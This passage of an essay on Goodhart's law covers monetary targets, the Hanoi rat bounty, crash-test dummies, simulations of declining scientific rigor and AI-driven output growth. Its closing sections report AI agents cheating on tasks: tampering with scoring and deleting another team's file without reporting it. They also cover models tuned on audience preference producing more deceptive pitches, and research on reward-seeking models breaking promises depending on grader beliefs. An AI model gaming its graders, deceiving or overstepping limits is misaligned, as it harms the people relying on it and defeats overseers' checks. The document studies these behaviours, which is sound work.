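The causal form fits better, because the reform changed how banks set their rates and this broke the relation between M3 and spending. The special deposits are the clearest example, because the Bank used them to restrain credit and they had the opposite effect. The reform is a less clear example, because it was meant to free banks from controls and let them compete.

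The extremal form fits too. The equations had no term for the spread, and they worked only while it stayed constant. A treasurer might have followed the same rule before and after 1971, using whichever source of funds was cheaper, while only the rates he faced changed. On this reading, the old equations were incomplete, and the reform moved the economy into conditions where the missing term mattered. Hacche considered both explanations and thought that a change of structure was especially applicable. When he added the interest rate on large deposits from late 1971, the M3 equation fitted better, but the new term didn't account for all of the earlier errors.

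The two readings are hard to separate because both imply that even a perfect analysis of the British data available in 1971 could not have shown what a changing spread would do. M1 is a rough control because it went through the same reform and boom but excluded the deposits that companies were borrowing to build up. It stayed close to its forecasts, so the boom alone is unlikely to have caused M3's equation to fail.

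Goodhart probably did not have one of the four forms in mind. The economists Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen wrote a 2003 chapter on the law's origins and meaning. As quoted in *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), they give his sentence with its opening words, "Ignoring Goodhart's law", so he mentioned the law only to set it aside.

According to his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart made the remark because relations between money and incomes had broken down in many countries by 1975, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. Part of this could be regressional. Each country tended to choose the measure whose relation with incomes had been the most stable so far. Some of that stability was presumably luck, so the chosen measure should have disappointed more than the others. But losing that luck would only make it about as unreliable as the others.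 If it did worse than they did, something about choosing it must have damaged its relation with incomes.

The entry offers two possible explanations. The first is that the people under control have an incentive to meet the target. The second is that the authorities want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behavior or overlook manipulation. The corset came before Britain had formal monetary targets, but it closely fits the second explanation.

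## Adversarial: strategic gaming, and selection that looks like it

In the adversarial form, a second party cares about the number being measured and has different goals from the regulator. The banks that expanded Britain's money supply after 1971 don't fit this form, because they wanted market share and none of them cared what happened to M3.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this party the agent and divide the adversarial form by why the agent cares about the metric. In *misalignment*, the agent already has a goal that the regulator overlooks or underestimates, and it knows the regulator will choose by the metric. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator gives the agent a reason to care, usually by paying for a higher number.

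### A consultant's shortlist

Manheim and Garrabrant treat Campbell's law as a kind of misalignment and give a small model of it. The city's panel still scores each bus bid as

M_R = G_R + X,

where G_R is the bid's value to passengers and X is the panel's error. Suppose the city now hires a consultant to cut the pile of bids down to a shortlist. He owns shares in a fuel supplier, and G_A is how much a bid would earn him. He also knows the panel well enough to predict which bids it will overrate, perhaps the ones with glossy brochures. He ranks the bids by

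M_A = G_A × X.

This product is positive for bids that would earn him money and that the panel will overrate, and for bids that would lose him money and that the panel will underrate. He keeps these bids and throws out the rest. If the three quantities are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, he keeps half the bids. On average, they are no more profitable for him than the ones he threw out, so an auditor who compared the two groups by his profit would find nothing wrong.

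The panel then takes the top tenth of the shortlist. It overrates most of these bids, and every overrated bid still on the list benefits him. The chosen bids earn him 0.72 on average, compared with 0 if the panel had scored the whole pile.

Passengers lose nothing in this version, since the chosen bids are worth 1.24 to them with or without the consultant. If he kept only the tenth of the bids with the highest product, the shortlist would contain larger errors and the panel's choices would be worth about 1.20. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that such an agent makes the metric less useful to the regulator, but in this example the loss is slight, and a city that tracked only how well its passengers were served might never notice him.

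The scheme depends on foresight. A clerk who threw out half the bids at random would gain nothing from the panel's choice.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

When a regulator pays for a metric, the agent adds that metric to its existing goal. The term "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial Delhi, where British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and residents bred cobras to collect the money. *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) says there is little historical evidence for the story, and *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* (Friends of Snakes Society) calls it one of the longest-running myths in economic history.

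The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902 has better sources. In 1995 the historian Michael Vann found a file in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence called "Destruction of Animals in the City". It held about a hundred identical forms with daily totals of dead rats from April to July 1902 and no explanation, as he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. He pieced the rest together from other archives over many years.

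The French had built modern sewers under their part of Hanoi in the 1890s, and brown rats that arrived on ships and trains from China moved into them. Researchers had recently found that rat fleas spread plague. The city first told its sewer workers to hunt the rats, but they went on strike, so it offered the bounty to the public. Officials asked only for the tails because they didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*.

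The daily count rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days. It peaked at 20,112 on June 21, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, and later fell to zero. The tailless rats and the rat farms came to light after about three months, along with a network that smuggled rats from all over northern Vietnam.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the officials had considered only one cause of tails, people hunting rats in Hanoi. Farming and smuggling were further causes that hardly existed before the bounty. Paying for tails also made the scheme easy to exploit, because a catcher could take the tail and leave the rat to breed. If the residents had only chosen which rats to chase, such as those in the street over those in the sewers, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the result a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent selects without changing how the metric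 arises.

The forms can't show how many of the tails came from farms. But the farms are strong evidence of intent, since it is hard to see why anyone would breed sewer rats without expecting to sell the tails. Vann also sees the trade as resistance to colonial rule, in which case some residents had a goal besides money.

### Car makers and one crash-test dummy

Intent is harder to establish when those being measured meet a regulator's target through legitimate work. In 1994 a US rule began requiring cars to pass a side-impact test that used a single type of dummy. The dummy had the build of an average American man of the 1960s, about 5'8" and 170 pounds, because the Department of Transportation had reused parts from older dummies.

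In *Measurement for Dummies*, Wu (2025) asked who benefited from the rule. Some car models were due for a redesign soon after the rule and others later, so she could compare cars from before and after their redesign that were on the road in the same years (the method is described in her 2022 doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Role of Metrics in Innovation*). According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the 2025 article, *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*, the study covers more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007. The risk of death fell by about 72% for people of roughly the dummy's height and weight, and by about 41% for everyone else.

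Much of the difference came from the firms. Wu checked whether each firm had a record of fixing safety problems before the government ordered a recall, and whether its earlier patents drew on the science of measurement and testing. Firms with both traits cut deaths by about 54% across all occupants, while firms with neither cut them by about 63% for people of the dummy's size, with no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. Firms without a testing culture also tended to rely on steel and thicker padding, which added about 39 pounds to each car.

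The rule clearly saved lives, so the proxy did not collapse. For the narrow firms, though, a good test result was evidence of safety for only one size of body. This looks like gaming, but in her thesis Wu suggests another explanation, "metric myopia", in which a firm that knows little about crash safety may mistake the metric for the whole problem. The case is adversarial if the engineers knew that a car safe for the dummy was not safe for everyone and wanted to save money. If they believed it was safe for everyone, they shared the regulator's goal and the case is not adversarial, even though the car could be the same.

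### Laboratories where nobody cheats

Car makers at least aimed at the test. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modeled a case in which nobody aims at the metric at all. Their goal is sound research, their proxy is the number of papers a laboratory publishes, and they assume that every scientist has complete integrity. The version in which carelessness can spread works like this:

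1. There are 100 laboratories. Each has a *power*, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, fixed here at 0.8. Each also has an *effort*, e, between 1 and 100, which starts at 75.
2. In every round, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so careful laboratories work more slowly.
3. One hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory gets a positive result for a true hypothesis with probability W, and for a false one with probability α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e). Less effort therefore means more false positives.
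4. The laboratory publishes every positive result and earns a point for it. Nobody publishes negative results.
5. At the end of the round, one laboratory closes and another opens. The program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and copies the one with the most points. The copy has a 1% chance of differing slightly in effort, in a random direction.

No laboratory ever changes its own effort. The equations give these results for a careful, a careless and a maximally careless laboratory:

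| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | True papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

Careless laboratories publish more, so the program copies them more often. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each. Effort dropped to a low level, and false findings came to dominate the literature. When they held effort fixed and let power change, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1, so laboratories confirmed every hypothesis they tested.

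The table also shows that the most careless laboratory publishes more true findings than the careful one, because it runs more studies with the same power. A reader who could tell which papers were true would be better off with the careless laboratory's papers. The harm comes from the 60 false papers it publishes alongside the eight true ones.

Replication didn't solve the problem. Smaldino and McElreath's program gave laboratories half a point for each published study they repeated, and took 100 points from any laboratory whose finding failed the check. Effort still fell to a low level, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were repeats. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and the program copied them because they had the longest publication lists.

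### What the 2023 rerun corrected

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the results depended on the original program. Kohrt's team wrote a new program from the published description before looking at the old code, and the original authors joined only later, to discuss the results. The new program reproduced four of the five results figures, and for two of those four, the final values were within 1% of the originals.

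The exception was the run in which laboratories could also evolve how often they repeated other people's studies. Because of an error, the original code always used the starting rate of 1%, whatever rate a laboratory had inherited, so inheriting a higher rate could neither help nor hurt. In the corrected run, the share of repeats climbed to nearly 100% around round 730,000 and then fell.

The scoring explains the surge. A repeat always earns half a point, whereas a careful laboratory's new study has a 12.5% chance of earning a full one. Leaving penalties aside, new studies earn more on average only when the chance of a positive result exceeds one half, which happens once effort is below about 3.6. So laboratories first competed to do quick, careless repeats, and by the time new research earned more, effort had fallen almost to its minimum. The false-positive rate reached 0.67, much as in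 the original, and the main conclusion still holds. Kohrt and colleagues add that ordinary code review would probably not have caught the error.

### Sixty years of low power

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real research. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen showed that most psychology studies had too few participants or too much noise to detect the effects they sought, and called for improvement. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, covering social and behavioral research published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no upward trend.

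This fits the idea that something rewards weak methods, but it is limited evidence for the model, because effort keeps falling in the model and the record is flat. The averages also come from whole collections of papers, so they can't show whether individual laboratories changed. Smaldino and McElreath say the evidence is insufficient to decide whether researchers respond to incentives deliberately or do their best with methods that happen to spread, and they suspect a mixture of both.

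Bornmann and Osório (2026), in *The scientific game*, put much more weight on deliberate choice. They use game theory to argue that many distortions in science are "rational strategic adaptations". Their examples include authors who pad their reference lists to raise their own metrics, and papers that list honorary authors, who contributed nothing of substance. Adding an honorary author clearly involves intent, because somebody has to decide to do it. It is less clear that the decline in rigor does, and Bornmann and Osório cite Smaldino and McElreath's result that rigor can decline without intent.

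### Whether the pattern proves intent

An argument from the laboratories to gaming in general has two premises.

- People identify gaming by its pattern. The proxy rises, the goal doesn't, and activity has shifted toward whatever raises the proxy.
- Selection by the proxy produces this pattern even if nobody aims at the proxy.

The pattern therefore doesn't prove intent. This doesn't weaken other evidence an inspector may have, such as a rat farm or an incriminating memo.

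The pattern can still be evidence of strategy. Suppose it appears in nine out of ten institutions with strategists, and in six out of ten where only selection is at work. An inspector who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of strategy from 50% to 60% on seeing the pattern, which is not enough to accuse anyone. Flyvbjerg similarly inferred too much when he concluded from average cost overruns that promoters were dishonest.

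Real scientists have goals, such as getting a job, but those goals need not cause the shift. The model represents a laboratory as a few numbers, and a machine with its effort fixed at 15 would spread just as well. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), the process needs only a bottleneck in hiring and promotion, and an exploitable metric that goes with success at the bottleneck. Scientists may badly want to pass the bottleneck without ever adjusting their methods to do so. The hiring committee does use the proxy on purpose, but a rule that gave each post to the applicant with the longest publication list would have the same effect.

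A more serious objection is that selection only spreads exploits that already exist, so someone must first invent them. The model avoids this by having effort drift at random. Smaldino and McElreath concede that cheats may invent some of the strategies that later spread. They describe an experiment on the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The experimenters wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and put them on a university server. When Google indexed the papers, the experimenters' scores rose dramatically. Chance is unlikely to produce this scheme, because no step raises the score until all of them are in place. Effort, by contrast, can fall a little at a time, and each small drop brings a benefit.

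Blind selection can therefore find exploits made of small steps that are each rewarded, but it will probably miss the rest. An exploit it would miss needs only one inventor, though, if others then copy the successful laboratory's habits without knowing what they are for.

Strategists are also much faster than selection. The farmers of Hanoi needed three months at most. The model closes one laboratory in 100 each round, so a laboratory lasts about 100 rounds. A million rounds is therefore about 10,000 lifetimes, longer than any science has existed. This slowness is partly an artifact of the model, in which a new laboratory rarely differs from its parent, and then usually by only about one point of effort. Real laboratories differ much more to begin with. Suppose 1% of them work at effort 15 and the rest at 75, and each founds new ones in proportion to its papers. The careless ones publish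 about 2.5 times as much, so they make up half the field after five generations, or 50 years if a generation takes ten.

Smaldino and McElreath note that scientists who deliberately copy successful colleagues only speed up the change. So the objection is right about how fast the change happens, and strategists probably account for the early damage in most institutions. But the objection doesn't show that an institution without strategists would be safe.

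### Telling strategy from selection

Since the final pattern can be the same, an investigator has to look at how it came about.

One way to tell gaming from selection is to separate knowledge of the metric from its consequences. A strategist has to know, or guess, what the regulator measures, so no manager could aim at the score while the company with forty clinics kept its ranking secret. If the company now publishes the ranking and keeps the funding as it was, any sudden change in how the clinics work comes from people reacting to the ranking. A company could also announce a ranking a year before attaching money to it. Selection can't begin until the money moves, so any shift during that year must come from people anticipating it.

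Withdrawing the metric is a similar test. Strategists have no reason to continue once the reward ends, but habits that spread by selection can last as long as the people who learned them stay.

The speed of a change is a clue for the same reason, but not a conclusive one, because a regulator can select much harder from one year to the next. Smaldino and colleagues cite a study of cognitive psychologists in Canada in which new assistant professors averaged 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016. That rise is far too fast for methods to have spread through generations of students. Candidates may have learned to publish more, but if the number of applicants per job had grown, committees could have hired people with longer publication lists without any candidate changing.

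Following the same people or laboratories over time avoids this problem. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, no laboratory ever lowers its own effort, so the whole decline comes from replacement. If a funder starts to count papers and existing laboratories then cut corners, selection among laboratories can't explain the change.

Scores that pile up just above a threshold are another sign. Suppose that 40 schools have a pass rate of 58%, another 40 have 59%, and so on for 60% and 61%. The ministry then announces a bonus for every school that reaches 60%. The next year, the numbers might be:

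| Pass rate | Before the bonus | If schools react | If the ministry only closes schools below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| 59% | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| 61% | 40 | 58 | 40 |

If nobody reacts to a 60% cutoff, it removes the schools below it and adds none above it. A pile-up at 60% in the first year therefore means that somebody aimed for it, though it could have been examiners rounding up near misses rather than the schools. Selection could also create a pile-up over many generations of schools. If each extra point costs money, schools that stop at 60% have more left to expand, and new schools copy them. So a pile-up is good evidence of strategy only if it appears quickly.

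These tests show whether anyone aims at the metric, but not whether their goals differ from the regulator's. The car makers would fail all of them because they knew the dummy's size in advance and redesigned their cars to suit it, but some may have wanted exactly what the regulator wanted. To establish the adversarial form, an investigator would also need to know what the firm believed about the safety of people of other sizes.

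The adversarial form needs a second party with its own goals only because Manheim and Garrabrant define it that way, and the same damage can occur without one. If a university dismissed every researcher who had ever gamed a publication count but kept hiring by the count, the remaining honest researchers would still differ in how careful they were. The least careful would tend to have the longest publication lists, so the university would still tend to favor them in hiring.

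## What AI adds to an institution's optimization

Honest researchers can drift toward careless work when a university hires by publication count, and they need no computers to do it. The worry about AI is that it could make such processes much stronger. Suppose a hospital, a ministry or a company uses an AI system purely as an instrument. The argument that this worsens the extremal form runs as follows:

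1. AI lets the institution try far more options against its metric.
2. The extra options reach cases in which nobody has checked the metric against the goal.
3. In those cases the discrepancy is large, or does harm.
4. The institution doesn't correct the problem in time.

If all four premises hold, the institution serves its goal worse than it did with weaker tools, even if the AI itself has no goals.

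AI can multiply an institution's options without producing large discrepancies between the metric and the goal. With light-tailed errors, the goal can keep rising however strongly the institution selects, so the claim of large discrepancies needs its own evidence. Showing that the metric has risen faster than the goal is not enough, because gaming and acting directly on the number also produce that pattern. Evidence specific to the extremal form would show that the institution picked options for their scores, that the scores were a fair guide to the goal over the ordinary range, and that options scoring above that range turned out worse than the earlier relation predicts.

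### More output and more selection

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect more options. They expect the cost of automating any work that a metric can capture to fall toward the price of computing power, while the cost of verifying the results stays tied to human time. An institution that used to compare three plans could then compare three thousand for about the same money.

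Software companies offer some of the best field data because they log so much of their work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it puts the change into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company labeled almost none of the pull requests as AI-authored at the start and about 90% at the end.

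AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times at the April 2026 level of use. Other statistical methods give average effects of adoption from 14% to 42%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted the commits, or saved code changes, of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

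These are large increases in output, but an institution can produce more without selecting any harder. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers merged 91% of pull requests before the mandate and 85% at the end. Accepting 85% applies about 0.23 bits of selection, compared with 0.14 bits at 91%. Both are far below the selection strength at which an extremal failure would be likely, unless the errors had very thick tails.

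Harder selection could still happen out of sight. A developer might ask an agent for five versions of a change and submit only the one that passes the tests, and the pull request wouldn't show the other four. The company's spending may partly reflect this. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of only about 1.7, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Discarded drafts could explain part of that increase, but so could longer tasks or agents that read more of the code before changing it.

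### Code that no person has read

Catalini and colleagues sort work by whether machines can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to check it. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone", and expect it to grow because competition pushes firms to deploy what they cannot verify. They also point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results a person could judge in seconds. So adopting AI doesn't automatically leave an institution with work it can't check.

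The company He and colleagues studied did move toward code that people hadn't checked. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

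If those shares apply to the average developer, people commented on about 8 of each developer's pull requests a month before the mandate and about 9 at the end. The amount of careful review hardly changed, while the amount of code doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 2 per developer per month to about 14.

The trend in open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes code from 224 organizations. The review rate for pull requests without traces of AI has stayed at about 80% since early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. The rate for those with traces of AI, which made up 17% of the total by the end, was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors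 the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, but their work was reviewed less than others' even before agents arrived.

None of this quite establishes that AI reaches cases where the metric is untested, because unread code can be ordinary. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is still an ordinary size. Language models also learn from what people have written, so a thousand staff rosters drafted by one would probably look more like normal rosters than a thousand random ones would. The old relation between appointments and health would then be more likely to hold among them. That advantage shrinks if the institution then tunes the model against its metric, since tuning moves the drafts away from what people used to write.

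### Reverts, releases and downloads

Evidence from the same company mostly suggests that the extra code was not worse. Reverts, which can undo faulty changes, rose 1.4 times per developer while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share. After merging an AI-authored change, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in that repository within two weeks than to open a new feature.

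He and colleagues also checked whether developers were gaming the target. If developers had been responding to it, output should have risen soon after June 2025 among all of them, whether or not they used AI. Instead, each developer's output rose when they started using AI, and it doubled only after about nine months of use. The pieces of work got bigger, so developers weren't splitting their work to raise the count. Features rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, so they weren't filling the count with routine maintenance either. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

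These checks are good at catching the ways people would game the count without AI. They are weaker against someone with an agent, who can order another large feature in a few minutes and so has no need to split anything. He and colleagues accept that none of the checks measures what the added code accomplishes. Counting reverts also misses slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair two years later. The researchers couldn't tell whether the jump in bug fixes came from developers fixing old defects or new ones.

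The case mainly shows growth in volume. If it contains a Goodhart effect, the causal form fits best. A merged pull request used to imply that a person had probably looked at it, but late in the period the company began letting automated reviewers approve some changes. That alters what the count means, whether or not the code got worse. He and his colleagues also regard the company as a near-ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so other firms may do less well.

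Demirer and colleagues measured an outcome closer to the goal. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. They therefore made up to about 2.2 times as many commits per release as before. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and publish it, so extra code piles up behind the people who do these things. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that the two count equally. Output is then

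Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by 24%. If A rises without limit, Y never gains more than 26%. Actual releases did a little better than this rough calculation, but it shows how a goal can level off while the proxy keeps climbing.

This case fits the causal form better than the extremal form, although the two overlap here. It resembles the extremal form because someone who had learned from the old data that more commits go with more releases would have predicted far too many releases, much as the foundation with the homework rule predicted too much learning. But the developers who now make 2.8 times as many commits didn't reach that number through selection. They got a tool that raises commits without raising the human effort that used to come with them, which makes their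 case like that of the council that replaced the light bulbs in its stairwells. Under either reading, the goal rose, and the study's findings don't depend on anyone having used commits as a target.

### Pitches tuned to win

El and Zou (2025) tested the argument more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They tuned two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a competitive score and then checked for deception. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles.

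The training went like this:

1. The model wrote two versions of a text for the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by the model GPT-4o-mini and each with its own biography, compared the two, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.
3. El and Zou kept the version that the majority preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought.
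4. They repeated this for 1,024 items per task, then tested the tuned model against the original on 1,024 new ones.

A separate model, GPT-4o, then looked for false or harmful claims. The table shows the runs with text feedback. An audience with no preference would choose the tuned model's text 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Audience chose the tuned text | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
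|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pair of pitches for a Garmin watch case, the original model didn't mention the material, while the tuned model described it as soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, the tuned model gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Deception rose in five of the six rows even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

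The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. The 14% rise is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, averaged over three passes of the checker. In two of those passes, the checker flagged the same share of pitches for the original and the tuned model, so the whole difference comes from the remaining pass. The evidence for Qwen's rise on social media is much stronger, with roughly 17 deceptive posts in 1,024 before tuning and 49 after.

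Deception was also only loosely related to success. Qwen's sales barely rose, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 40%. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten comparisons, but each correlation seems to be based on only three points, the original model and its two tuned versions. A model tuned on randomly chosen texts would be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of tuning itself.

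Simulated audiences can support some claims about firms but not others. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the tuned version, and people chose the tuned model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That is very close to the simulated figure, so the gain in appeal seems to carry over to people.

The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so a false claim hurt the model's results only if it sounded wrong. A real customer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and the firm's sales figures would eventually reflect some of this. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication. They also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies. The gains in appeal persisted, and populist rhetoric and sales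 misrepresentation still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but the average rise in election disinformation fell to zero.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a firm can get more deception than it asked for by tuning a model on a signal that doesn't measure truth, but poor evidence of how much deception real firms would get.

Which form of Goodhart's law this case shows depends on whose goal we consider. A seller who cares only about sales got roughly what they wanted. The buyer wants a good product but chooses by the pitch, and the tuned model made the pitch more appealing without improving the product. This would be the adversarial form if the seller had planned it. But the training only kept whichever text won, so the case is closer to Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories, where careless methods spread without anyone planning it.

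Little of this looks like extremal Goodhart. Keeping the better of two drafts is one bit of optimization, and if everybody ranked texts the same way, that draft would beat a third one two times in three. The tuned models beat the originals at most 58% of the time in these runs, so tuning moved the texts up the audience's scale by less than one bit. The pitches went wrong within the ordinary range because the score left out honesty from the start.

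### Numbers that AI makes cheap to raise

Some metrics fail because AI makes a good score easy to get without much searching. Companies have started to expect employees to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. If a firm went further and scored its staff by tokens, the units of text that AI providers bill for, any developer could raise their score by leaving an agent running overnight on a task that nobody needed. At He and colleagues' company, a score based on AI spending would have shown a twentyfold improvement in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times.

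That would be an ordinary cobra effect, with tokens counted instead of rat tails. AI adds no search here because it is only what the firm counts.

The city's bus contract could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the panel gives extra points to bids that discuss the city's routes street by street. Writing such a bid used to take weeks, so mostly companies that were serious about the city bothered. With a language model, any company can produce one in an afternoon. Soon every bid earns the points, and they no longer distinguish the serious companies from the rest. No bid is extreme, because the average one now looks the way the good ones used to. The bidders broke the link between detail and effort for their own reasons, so this is the adversarial form working through the causal one. An employer who judges applicants by how well their cover letters fit the job has the same problem.

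### What is left for the extremal form

There is little field evidence that AI has worsened the extremal form inside institutions. Demirer and colleagues' result comes closest, but in their data the goal still rose, only more slowly than the proxy. The pull request data mostly show an increase in volume. The clearest signs of harm were in the tuned pitches, and they appeared at less than one bit of optimization.

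Better support comes from the mathematics of heavy tails and from laboratory tests of reward models. Even in those tests, choosing among more candidates rarely made answers worse. An institution whose metric has heavy-tailed errors should expect trouble if AI gives it many more options to choose from, but few institutions know whether their metric has such errors.

Thin evidence is only weak evidence of absence here, because institutions rarely keep the options they reject and none of these studies varied how hard anyone selected. A company could vary this fairly easily. Suppose a program drafts staff rosters for the clinics and ranks them by number of appointments. Each week, the company could choose at random whether to use the best of ten rosters, a thousand or a hundred thousand (about 3, 10 and 17 bits of selection), then count how many patients with diabetes get a diagnosis. If diagnoses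 hold up at 3 and 10 bits but drop at 17, the extremal form is the cause. If they drop with every extra appointment from the beginning, the number of appointments was a poor proxy all along. Managers wouldn't choose the roster, so their scheming couldn't explain the result.

### When the instrument cheats

The argument relies on the assumption that only institutions have goals, but AI agents don't always behave like instruments. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in safety testing, publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

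Cheating here includes tampering with whatever scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The agent may have had an aim of its own, either to get a good score or to make its work look finished. It would then be a measured party, and a company that gave it work would face the adversarial form from one of its own tools. Or the agent may have had no such aim, and training that rewarded high scores may have strengthened whatever habits earned them, including deleting large files without asking who needed them. The agent would then be like a laboratory in Smaldino and McElreath's model, which is careless because selection favored careless methods.

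The deleted file fits both readings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They point out that a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without considering who is grading it. A *reward-seeker*, in their terms, acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

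They took a model and made two copies. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

grader gap = (share of answers in style f when the grader prefers f) − (share in style f when the grader prefers the opposite).

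If the first copy uses style f in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit writes the same way in both copies, so its gap is zero. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap.

As with publishing the clinics' secret ranking, if behavior changes when only the belief about the metric changes, something is responding to the metric.

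Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to widen as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then couldn't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

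This makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Training by reward is a form of selection without a goal, but in this run it produced a model whose behavior increasingly depended on an outcome it represented. Selection explains how the model came to act on an aim. The blind-rule test therefore has to assess the training process and the trained agent separately. The training process counts as blind, but the agent does not if it adjusts its actions to what it expects a grader to approve.

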